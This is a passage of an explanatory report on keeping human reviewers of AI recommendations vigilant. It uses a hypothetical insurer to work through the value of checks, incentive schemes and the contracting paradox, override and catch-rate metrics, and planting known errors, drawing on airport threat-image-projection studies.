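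People may also add value where the AI's confidence is unreliable. The fact-checking policy worked because its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often statements turned out to be true. GPT-4o's raw scores weren't guaranteed to be calibrated, so the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. An organisation can do the same with its own past cases, but the adjustment may stop working for new kinds of cases.

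How an organisation obtains the AI's confidence also matters. GPT-4o was right 73.3% of the time when researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability.

### The value of a check

Even where the AI is usually right, a check can be worthwhile if a missed error costs enough. The value of a check is the expected loss that a careful review prevents, minus the harm from wrongful overrides and the cost of the reviewer's time:

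*V* = *pcL* − (1 − *p*)*hW* − *T*

Here *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *L* is the cost of an uncaught error. *h* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns, *W* is the cost of each such override and *T* is the cost of the extra time.

With the invented insurer's figures, a check prevents an average loss of 5% × 80% × $2,000 = $80. Wrongful overrides cost 95% × 2% × $500 = $9.50, and the nine extra minutes cost $9. The value of a check is

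$80 − $9.50 − $9 = $61.50

The five-minute override form would take about another 30 cents off the $61.50. The $61.50 also leaves out the cost of motivating the reviewer to do the check, so it is the most the insurer should spend on that motivation.

If only 0.5% of recommendations are wrong, the same check prevents an average loss of $8, and its value falls to about −$11. Setting *V* to zero gives the break-even error rate:

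*p* = (*hW* + *T*) / (*cL* + *hW*) = 19 / 1,610 ≈ 1.2%

Small errors in the AI's stated confidence can therefore change whether a check is worthwhile. At a stated confidence of 99%, a check loses about $3 on average if that figure is accurate, but gains $61.50 if only 95% of those recommendations are correct.

The cost of an error matters just as much. Suppose wrongly refusing a particular kind of claim costs the insurer $50,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check is now worth about $181, and checking is worthwhile unless errors are rarer than about one in 2,100.

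The calculation also depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. If the insurer's reviewers did no better, each check would lose more than $100 when 5% of recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, as originally assumed, checking stops being worthwhile once they also overturn about 15% of correct recommendations. An insurer in that position should train its reviewers or automate the decision before it considers rewarding more challenges.

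### Sorting cases into automatic, sampled and fully reviewed

An average value of $61.50 doesn't mean that the insurer should check everything. It should first group its claims by features it knows before the decision, such as the type of claim, the amount at stake and the AI's calibrated confidence. Experienced staff then re-examine a random sample from each group, including recommendations that reviewers accepted, to estimate the error rate. Suppose they find the following:

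| Group | Recommendations per week | Error rate | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual claims or low AI confidence | 100 | 35% | $544.50 |
| Moderately complex claims | 300 | 4% | $45.40 |
| Routine claims | 600 | 0.5% | −$10.95 |

Checking all 1,000 recommendations would gain $61,500 a week and take 150 extra hours. Checking only the first two groups would gain $68,070 and take 60 hours. Checking the first group alone would provide 80% of that $68,070 in 15 hours.

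If there isn't enough time even for that, the insurer should start with the checks that are worth most per minute. Under the quotas in the audit, its ten reviewers could make only 20 proper checks a week between them. These checks would gain about $1,200 if the reviewers chose claims at random and almost $10,900 if they chose them from the first group. The table probably exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that reviewers are equally good at all three kinds of claim. In the fact-checking experiment, the cases on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people.

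The insurer can then assign each group to one of three treatments:

- **Full review** if the estimated error rate is above the break-even point. New kinds of claim also belong here until the insurer has enough data to estimate their error rate.
- **Sampled review** if the estimate is below the break-even point but could plausibly be above it. Reviewers check a random share of the claims, and the rest go through.
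- **Automatic** if even the highest plausible error rate is below the break-even point.

Suppose staff re-examine 600 routine claims and find three errors. The estimated error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, which includes the break-even rate of 1.2%, so the insurer should keep sampling. If it later finds ten errors in 2,000 claims, the interval narrows to about 0.2% to 0.9%. This is below the break-even rate, so the insurer can automate this group of claims.

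Sampling costs money but lets the insurer notice when the error rate changes. Checking 30 of the 600 routine claims each week would lose the insurer about $330. Reviewers would normally catch about one error every two months. If the error rate rose to 5%, they would catch about five in four weeks, and the insurer would know to bring back full review. For the same reason, the insurer should occasionally re-examine claims in the automatic group and repeat the whole exercise whenever it changes the AI system.

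Sorting also makes it easier for reviewers to take their job seriously. More than a third of the recommendations in the first group are wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, so a careful reviewer will regularly find errors there. An insurer that pays bonuses for correct challenges could limit the bonuses to this group.

Sorting cases can still help when a person must decide every one, perhaps because the public expects it. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing them the AI's exact probability.

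### Who has the final say

The value of a check depends on the reviewer making a real effort, which depends partly on who has final authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organisation that can let either a person or an AI make the final decision in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organisation wants, but the person has to work to find out which option is better, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. An organisation that needs this effort may therefore do better to leave the person in charge, even when the AI would make the better decision.

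The model also implies that an organisation that needs human effort may want to spend less on making the AI reliable, or even choose an AI whose preferences differ from the reviewer's. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) illustrates this with hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. An AI without that bias would recommend candidates they don't favour, so they would have to read the applications closely to argue for their own choices. But they would be using that extra effort to defend their bias. Letting the AI overrule the managers would reduce the bias, though the managers would lose interest.

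Results differ on how much a better AI reduces people's effort. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by about 10%, but accuracy still rose. These results are too mixed to justify making an AI worse on purpose.

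The point about authority is easier to apply. An insurer that wants careful work on difficult claims should let the reviewer's decision stand in most cases and give its reasons when it overrules one. It shouldn't name a reviewer for claims it has decided to automate, since someone who can't change the outcome has little reason to read the file.

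## Working out how large a reward a check needs

The hypothetical insurer gains about $45 from a check on a moderately complex claim, but the reviewer spends nine minutes on the check and receives none of that money. The amount the insurer must pay to get the check done depends mainly on whether it can tell that the reviewer did it.

### When accepting is the rational choice

Holstein and colleagues model a reviewer who can either accept the AI's recommendation or work out the answer independently. The reviewer earns a reward γ if the final decision is right and receives a penalty β if it is wrong. Working out the answer takes effort λ, in time or mental strain, whatever the result. The AI is right with probability *P*ₐ, and a reviewer who works out the answer is right with probability *P*ₕ.

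Accepting has an expected payoff of

*P*ₐγ − (1 − *P*ₐ)β

and doing the work has an expected payoff of

*P*ₕγ − (1 − *P*ₕ)β − λ

A rational reviewer accepts if the first is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both and dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance rule:

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose γ and β are both $10, λ is $2 and the reviewer would be right 90% of the time. The last term is 2/20, or 0.10, so the reviewer accepts recommendations from any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, both choices are worth $6. This reviewer knows both probabilities and reasons correctly, so training or better explanations wouldn't change the decision.

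Holstein and colleagues treat this as overreliance, but whether it does any harm depends on how much a wrong decision costs the organisation. If a wrong decision costs $20 more than a right one, ten extra percentage points of accuracy are worth $2, which equals the cost of the effort, so accepting loses nothing. If it costs $2,000 more, the same ten points are worth $200, and the organisation loses that amount so that the reviewer can save $2 of effort.

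Their remedy is a bonus θ for a reviewer who works independently and gets the answer right. It raises the expected payoff from doing the work by *P*ₕθ, and the rule becomes

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ + (*P*ₕθ − λ)/(γ + β)

The last term is zero when θ = λ/*P*ₕ, which here is 2/0.9, or about $2.22. The reviewer earns this bonus 90% of the time, so on average it covers the $2 of effort. But a bonus of $4.44 would raise the threshold to 100%, and with anything higher the reviewer would redo the AI's work even if the AI were never wrong.

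An organisation can pay this bonus only if it knows who did the work. Participants in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues chose openly between accepting the AI's recommendation and answering for themselves, but a claims system usually records only the decision. The insurer may therefore pay for accuracy instead.

### Paying for correct decisions

At the insurer, an unread approval is right 95% of the time. A proper check catches 80% of the errors, which raises accuracy to 99%, leaving aside for now the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overturn. Suppose the nine extra minutes are worth $9 to the reviewer, as they are to the insurer. By the acceptance rule, the reviewer will check only if γ + β is at least 9/0.04, or $225.

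If the insurer uses rewards alone, the pay for each correct decision must reach

*R* = *T*/(*cp*) = 9/(0.8*p*)

where *T* is the cost of the extra time, *c* the catch rate and *p* the chance that the recommendation is wrong. That is $225 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and $2,250 when 0.5% are. If the insurer could see who had checked, the bonus proposed by Holstein and colleagues would cost only about $9 in either case. Accuracy pay costs so much more because the insurer pays for every correct decision, and most of them would have been correct anyway.

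The three groups of claims from the sorting exercise need very different amounts:

| Group | Error rate | Pay needed per correct decision | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual claims or low AI confidence | 35% | $32 | $544.50 |
| Moderately complex claims | 4% | $281 | $45.40 |
| Routine claims | 0.5% | $2,250 | −$10.95 |

Accuracy pay is good value in the first group but wastes money in the other two. With the insurer's figures, a check is worth doing once about 1.2% of recommendations are wrong, but accuracy pay is worth its cost only above about 9%. Many checks fall between those rates, so the insurer wants them done but can't justify using accuracy pay to get them.

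Wrongful overrides increase the reward a check needs. If a reviewer who checks also overturns 2% of correct recommendations, checking at a 5% error rate raises accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, and the accuracy pay must rise to about $429. Below an error rate of about 2.4%, checking makes the reviewer less likely to be right. No amount of accuracy pay will then persuade a self-interested reviewer to check, even if the errors do far more harm than the wrongful overrides.

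Real reviewers can also check a file more or less thoroughly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into verification and loses something when the task fails. The benefit of verifying is still proportional to the AI's error rate, so even with a penalty for failure, the incentive to verify weakens as the AI makes fewer errors. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can also move the worker abruptly from doing a task by hand to handing it over, sometimes with no verification at all, so a manager may get little warning.

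### The contracting paradox

It hardly matters that checks on routine claims are expensive to buy, since they aren't worth doing. The difficulty is with errors that are rare and very costly. Suppose 0.5% of recommendations are wrong, an uncaught error costs $200,000 and reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. The insurer's average costs per claim are then:

| Arrangement | Uncaught errors | Effort or pay | Total |
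|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Check, if the insurer could see the effort and pay only for that | $200 | $9 | $209 |
| Check, with pay for each correct decision | $200 | about $2,250 | about $2,450 |

A check is worth about $790, the difference between the first two totals. If reviewers overturned 2% of correct recommendations, it would still be worth about $780, but no amount of accuracy pay would get them to do it. Even if they never overturned a correct recommendation, accuracy pay would cost nearly three times what the check is worth, so the insurer does better to drop the check and accept the errors.

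Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, people must be paid more to stay vigilant, and an organisation may eventually give up human review even when it would have produced the best result. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager may respond by limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

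The last of these, using a less accurate AI, can save the insurer money. Suppose careful reviewers catch 95% of errors instead of 80%. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time, with reviewers on accuracy pay, would cost the insurer about $615 a claim, including the errors they still missed. The better AI would cost $1,000 a claim without review and about $1,940 with it. Finding a cheaper way to reward checking would save the insurer far more than using the worse AI.

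The initiative's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. For example, the insurer's reviewers know that many of the AI's recommendations on unusual claims are wrong, so $32 per correct decision is enough to make checking worthwhile.

Putting in less effort as AI improves isn't necessarily harmful. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers with limited time, who spend less of it on each project as AI improves and complete more projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as it improves. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. Telling reviewers the AI's measured error rate is therefore a simple precaution when they overrate it, though it doesn't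 give them a reason to look for the errors that remain.

### Rewarding a whole record

Paying separately for each correct decision is crude, and a cleverer scheme might cost less. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove two results about how much less. In their model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* at a cost *c*(*e*) and catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). The final decision is right with probability

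1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

Extra effort catches more errors but has diminishing returns, and its cost rises at least in proportion.

The first result assumes that pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct decision and that the reviewer cares only about average pay and effort. To keep effort above any chosen minimum, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on that minimum. This is because a little more effort improves the chance of a correct decision by only *p* times the improvement in the catch rate. Halving *p* therefore halves the benefit of extra effort to the reviewer, so the reward has to double.

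The second result covers any payment rule that looks only at which decisions were right and never pays less for getting more of them right. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other reviewers' answers. The expected payment must still be at least

μ⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*))

where μ converts money into its value to the reviewer and μ⁻¹ converts it back. This minimum also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% raises it by about 77%, while *C*/*p* rises tenfold. Neither formula gives the cost of an actual scheme, which may be much higher.

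The design of the reward can make a large difference, as a bonus for a perfect week shows. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 claims a week, 0.5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer never wrongly overrides. The reviewer has a perfect week about 90% of the time by checking everything and about 61% of the time by reading nothing. Checking all 100 claims costs $900 in effort, so a weekly bonus of about $3,010 makes it worthwhile. The bonus costs an average of $27 a claim, about 1% of $2,250.

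But the weekly scheme only postpones the problem, because it also costs about $2,250 a claim if the error rate falls to 0.005%. One mistake also forfeits the week's bonus, so a reviewer who learns of one on Monday has no reason to check anything until the following week. And if careful reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of correct recommendations, they will have a perfect week only about 12% of the time, so a colleague who reads nothing will be more likely to earn the bonus.

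Yin and colleagues assume a self-interested reviewer who knows the AI's error rate, the payment rule and how much effort improves the catch rate. They also assume that payments can't be negative, which is an important restriction. If the insurer could fine reviewers $2,250 for each uncaught error, the incentive would be the same as paying them $2,250 for each correct decision, because it depends only on γ + β. Careful reviewers would miss one error in 1,000 claims, so their fines would average $2.25 a claim. The insurer could compensate them for both the fines and the effort by paying $11.25 a claim.

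Fines would make checking cheap, but few people would take a job in which one honest mistake could cost them $2,250. Yin and colleagues instead propose that the organisation plant recommendations it knows are wrong, so that the reward for checking depends on how many it plants rather than on how often the AI fails.

### Evidence from recruiters

These models predict that people will work less carefully as an AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the experiment with 181 recruiters that Collins discusses. Each recruiter read 44 résumés and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The candidates' scores in an international survey of adult skills provided the correct answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time, and told those with an AI roughly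 how accurate it was. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The first 12 résumés were for practice. The estimates below come from the other 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per résumé | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
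| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

The difference in time spent per résumé between the two AI groups is large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. The difference therefore seems to come from the weaker AI making recruiters work harder rather than the better AI reducing their effort.

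The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. If the two AIs had the same effect, a gap of one percentage point or more would arise by chance about half the time. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Recruiters did slightly better with the better AI than with none, although that difference could also be due to chance. The account quoted by Collins suggests instead that the better AI made them worse.

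Collins points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. He also notes that the two groups received different descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures. One group was told its AI had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", and this wording may have influenced how hard people worked. He expects the effect on time to replicate but doubts that the effect on accuracy would.

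The later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also supports the prediction about effort, but not the idea that AI advice lowers accuracy. Neither experiment varied the size of the bonus along with the quality of the AI, so neither can show how quickly the necessary pay rises as the AI improves.

### When AI makes shortcuts easier

AI can also make careful work more expensive to sustain by making careless work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can work carefully, which always produces a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one with probability *q*. If the employer can pay only for good results and can't impose fines, the wage for a good result must be at least

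*w* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(1 − *q*)

where *c*₁ is the effort cost of careful work and *c*₀ that of the minimum. The insurer's $225 follows the same logic, with $9 of extra effort divided by a four-point improvement in the chance of success.

The contracting paradox comes from the bottom of this fraction, because a better AI makes the minimum succeed more often. Fahn and colleagues focus on the top, assuming that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Suppose that, before AI, handling a claim carefully took $20 of effort and doing the minimum took $12, and that the minimum succeeded 90% of the time. The wage for a good result had to be at least $80. AI then cuts these costs to $15 and $2. The gap between them grows from $8 to $13, so the wage must rise to at least $130.

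A reviewer's job could easily change in this way. If AI drafts the letter to the customer, the reviewer can approve it unread in seconds, but reading the evidence may take as long as before.

In the model, an employer may respond by giving up on careful work and replacing well-paid jobs that require judgment with standardised jobs that demand less and pay less. This can leave both the employer and the workers worse off. The change is most likely where workers have poor alternatives, because the wage needed to attract workers with good alternatives may already be high enough to make careful work worthwhile.

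Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related effect in finance. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking. But AI can also shift investment towards workers who need less of this extra pay, so it can raise or lower pay overall.

Fahn and colleagues' central assumption is that AI widens the gap in effort between careful and careless work. They support it with studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, but this evidence is only indirect, because a tool can raise weaker workers' output without widening that gap. An employer could test the assumption by timing both kinds of work before and after introducing an AI system.

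### Fixed salaries, pride and fear of dismissal

Most reviewers aren't paid separately for each decision, and some check carefully anyway. A fixed salary can help explain this, because reviewers with no quota to meet lose no money by reading a file. They bear only the extra tedium compared with whatever else they would be doing. If avoiding that tedium is worth 50 cents to them rather than $9, the accuracy pay needed at a 0.5% error rate falls from $2,250 to $125. The pay needed still rises as the AI improves, but removing a quota may do more to encourage careful checking than any bonus the insurer could afford.

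Professional pride can also replace a bonus, depending on what the reviewer takes pride in. Someone who enjoys catching errors will rarely get the chance. At a 0.5% error rate, a careful reviewer catches one error in every 250 checks, or about 42 hours of work, and would have to value each catch at $2,250 to think the effort worthwhile. But someone who hates signing an unread file has a reason to check every file, however rare errors are. If avoiding that discomfort is worth $9 a file to them, no bonus is needed. An organisation that relies on pride should therefore praise thorough checking, even when it ends in agreement.

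Working with AI may change the pride people take in their work. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and others, which found that collaborating with AI often improved performance but could undermine intrinsic motivation.

Fear of dismissal works like a large fine. Suppose a reviewer's job is worth $20,000 more than the next best one, and the insurer dismisses anyone who lets an error through. At a 0.5% error rate, skipping a check adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of an uncaught error. If every uncaught error comes to light, the added risk costs the reviewer an average of $80, which easily justifies $9 of effort. But a careful reviewer who handles 100 claims a week will still miss an error about every ten weeks, so the insurer would keep dismissing good staff.

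If only one error in ten is discovered, a careful reviewer will last about two years on average. But skipping a check then carries an expected loss of only $8, which is less than the value of the effort it saves. The threat is either too harsh on careful reviewers or too weak to make anyone careful, unless the insurer can tell a reviewer who read the case and missed the error from one who approved it unread.

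Legal liability has a similar limitation. Using a theoretical model, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, 2026) conclude that making the operators of AI systems liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor those systems.

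## Measuring whether reviewers really check

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, is the easiest figure to take from a decision log, but it is a poor measure of whether the reviewer checks. Suppose an AI is wrong 2.5% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its errors without rejecting any correct recommendations. That reviewer's override rate is 2%, the same as that of a colleague who reads nothing and rejects every fiftieth recommendation to appear diligent.

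The override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Here *p* is again the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *h* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. If the override rate falls from 6% to 2%, a manager can't tell whether the AI improved or the reviewers stopped reading. A minimum override rate would make matters worse because the quickest way to meet it is to reject claims at random.

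### Catch rate, override precision and time

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer stops. Override precision, the share of overrides that turn out to be right, shows whether the reviewer disagrees for good reasons. Precision takes less work to measure because it only requires re-examining the overrides. But a reviewer who rejects one obvious error a year and approves everything else unread has a precision of 100%.

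Precision also depends on which cases a reviewer receives. In the table, the hypothetical insurer's careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and overturns 2% of correct recommendations in each of the three groups of claims.

| Group | Error rate | Override rate | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual claims or low AI confidence | 35% | 29% | 96% |
| Moderately complex claims | 4% | 5% | 63% |
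| Routine claims | 0.5% | 2% | 17% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three groups, so ranking staff by either measure would mostly reward the people who get the unusual claims. Precision is more useful for judging whether overrides in a group do more good than harm. With uncaught errors four times as costly as wrongful overrides, the insurer's overrides save money if more than one in five is right. On routine claims, slightly fewer than one in five are right.

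The catch rate can mislead too, for a reason that signal detection theory explains. In this theory, which has its roots in radar, catching an error is a hit and a wrongful override is a false alarm. Each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, usually stronger when the recommendation is wrong, and the reviewer overrides once the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only a better ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones produces more hits at the same rate of false alarms. The usual measure of that ability is

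*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Somebody who overrides at random scores zero. The insurer's careful reviewers, at 80% and 2%, score about 2.9. Participants in the used-car experiment, at 39% and 28%, scored about 0.3.

Suppose the insurer praises reviewers only for their catch rate, and they lower their thresholds until they catch 90% of errors. If *d*′ stays the same, they will also overturn about 5.3% of correct recommendations. At the average error rate of 5%, the value of a check then falls from $61.50 to about $56, even though the reviewers' catch rate has risen.

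Time per decision, from opening a file to deciding, is most useful as a minimum threshold. A time as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds rules out a real review, but a time of ten minutes shows only that the file was open. Time is more informative when combined with the catch rate. A reviewer who is quick and misses many errors probably isn't reading, and may need a better incentive or a smaller workload. A slow reviewer who also misses many probably doesn't know what to look for, which a bonus won't fix.

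### Planting errors

An organisation can't easily calculate a catch rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. It can get around this by planting some errors itself. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principles of this method to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection, but most of the evidence comes from airport security.

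Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of about 1–4% of passengers' bags. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), a screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the X-ray image again without the item. If it didn't, staff search the bag.

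Planting errors can also help reviewers catch real ones, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. At the insurer, planting errors in 2% of routine claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers see from 0.5% to about 2.5%. But reviewers who expect more errors may also override recommendations on weaker evidence, so the insurer should track false alarms too, for example by including some test cases in which it knows the recommendation is right.

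Yin and colleagues describe two ways to plant errors. The first is to alter the AI's output before the reviewer sees it. The insurer might raise a recommended payment of $1,400 to $2,300 while leaving the evidence unchanged. It is easy to make many errors this way, but they must resemble the AI's own. A careful reviewer might reasonably accept a payment of $1,450, and any reviewer could reject one of $140,000 without opening the file.

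The second way is to reuse recommendations that the AI got wrong in the past and that people later corrected. These errors are realistic, but the organisation needs a stock of them, and they become dated when the AI changes. The stock also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so if the insurer draws only on errors its reviewers caught, its planted errors will be easier to catch than the ones it most needs to worry about. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods.

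The safest place to plant errors is in closed claims, where no payment depends on the reviewer's answer. Altering a recommendation on a live claim is riskier, because a reviewer who misses the error approves a wrong payment. The payment system should therefore block every planted case until the reviewer has seen the original recommendation and decided again, since a warning on the reviewer's screen isn't enough. The insurer should also leave urgent claims out of the scheme and remove planted cases from the data it uses to train the AI or estimate its error rate.

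### Paying for planted errors that reviewers catch

Planted errors also solve the main problem with accuracy pay, which becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In the scheme that Yin and colleagues propose, each case has a probability *ρ* of containing a planted error, and a reviewer who corrects one receives a bonus *b*. The reviewer then chooses the effort *e* at which

*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

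The left side is what a little more effort adds to the expected benefit from the bonus. It is the product of the planting rate, the value of the bonus to the reviewer and the improvement in the catch rate. The right side is the burden of that extra effort on the reviewer. The AI's error rate appears on neither side, so effort depends on how many errors the organisation plants and how much it pays, however good the AI becomes.

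At the insurer, a check costs the reviewer $9 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of cases, the bonus must be at least

*b* = 9/(0.02 × 0.8) = $562.50

A reviewer who checks every case earns the $562.50 bonus on 1.6% of them, an average of $9 a case. The insurer would pay the same average if it could watch the reviewer work. The bonus stays at $562.50 whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 0.005%.

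Planting errors in 1% of cases would double the bonus to $1,125, and planting them in 4% would halve it to about $281. The average cost stays at $9 a case, but rarer planted errors make a reviewer's income depend more on luck, and more frequent ones take up more time. If 2% of cases have planted errors, giving each of those a ten-minute check adds about 20 cents to the average cost of a case, plus the expense of preparing them.

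If the insurer pays the bonus for every rejection of a planted error, a reviewer could reject all claims unread and collect an average of $11.25 a case, more than a careful colleague earns. In the model, the reviewer has to submit the right answer, not just reject the wrong one. The insurer should likewise pay only when the reviewer identifies what is wrong, and should check for false alarms before paying anything.

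So far, Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulations, where simulated people were paid to correct an AI's labels for an American post-election survey and a set of protein data. To reach the same statistical precision, their method needed about 80% less money than three alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It still beat the alternatives on the survey data when the simulated people put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort the designers expected. But the simulated people responded to the bonus because the researchers programmed them to. The savings also come partly from choosing which items to label, so they don't show what an insurer would save.

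### Whether reviewers can recognise planted errors

A reviewer who could spot planted errors at a glance would correct those and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues show that the scheme can still work when reviewers partly recognize planted errors. The incentive depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary case contains one. If clues in the files lower that estimate from 2% to 1.6%, the insurer can restore the incentive by raising the bonus to about $703, but no bonus will work if the estimate falls to zero.

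Airport screeners sometimes recognise planted images as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a representative sample of these images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and 24% had visible flaws. For example, a bomb might pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in a tray.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether visual flaws in planted images make the items easier to find, using 83 professional screeners in a simulated version of their job. Items that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Screeners found items at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often, but only about one image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimated that without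 the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. This estimate depends on a statistical model, because the researchers didn't add or remove the flaws at random.

Easy bags, which had few overlapping objects, distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left them out, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the full set of planted images made screeners look better than they were. An insurer could make the same mistake by planting convincing errors in very simple claims.

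Realistic planted errors also have a drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that nothing in it was planted. Airports therefore also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. The insurer could reduce the same risk by showing reviewers real errors that their colleagues have caught.

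Covert tests can also show whether scores on planted images predict detection of real items. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. A screener whose planted score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Planted scores therefore give some indication of which reviewers detect more, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that a reviewer catches 80% of real errors.

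### What one reviewer's score can support

If 2% of claims contain planted errors, a reviewer who handles 100 claims a week sees 26 planted errors in a quarter. If the reviewer catches 21 of them (81%), the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 61% to 93%.

Catching 21 of 26 errors is enough to rule out serious neglect. A reviewer who checked only half the files would catch about 40% of errors, and would have roughly a 1 in 38,000 chance of catching 21 or more. But the score can't distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. If a colleague catches 17, the two may well be equally good, because the scores of two equally good reviewers would differ by at least four about a third of the time.

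Suppose the insurer retrains every reviewer who scores below 75%. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has a 25% chance of failing in any given quarter. If all ten reviewers are that good, an average of two or three will fail each quarter, usually different ones.

Buser and colleagues studied the same problem with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

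| Reliability | Planted images needed per person | Time at the insurer, at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | about 14 months |
| 0.8 | 214 | about 2 years |
| 0.9 | 481 | more than 4½ years |

By the same formula, 26 planted images give a reliability of about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation between scores would be noise. Insurance reviewers may differ from one another more than screeners do, which would make their scores more reliable, but the insurer would have to measure that.

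Scores also become less informative as everyone improves. Over the four years, detection rates rose and the differences between screeners shrank, so the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become better at the job or may just have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling data over time and using a large, representative set of threats.

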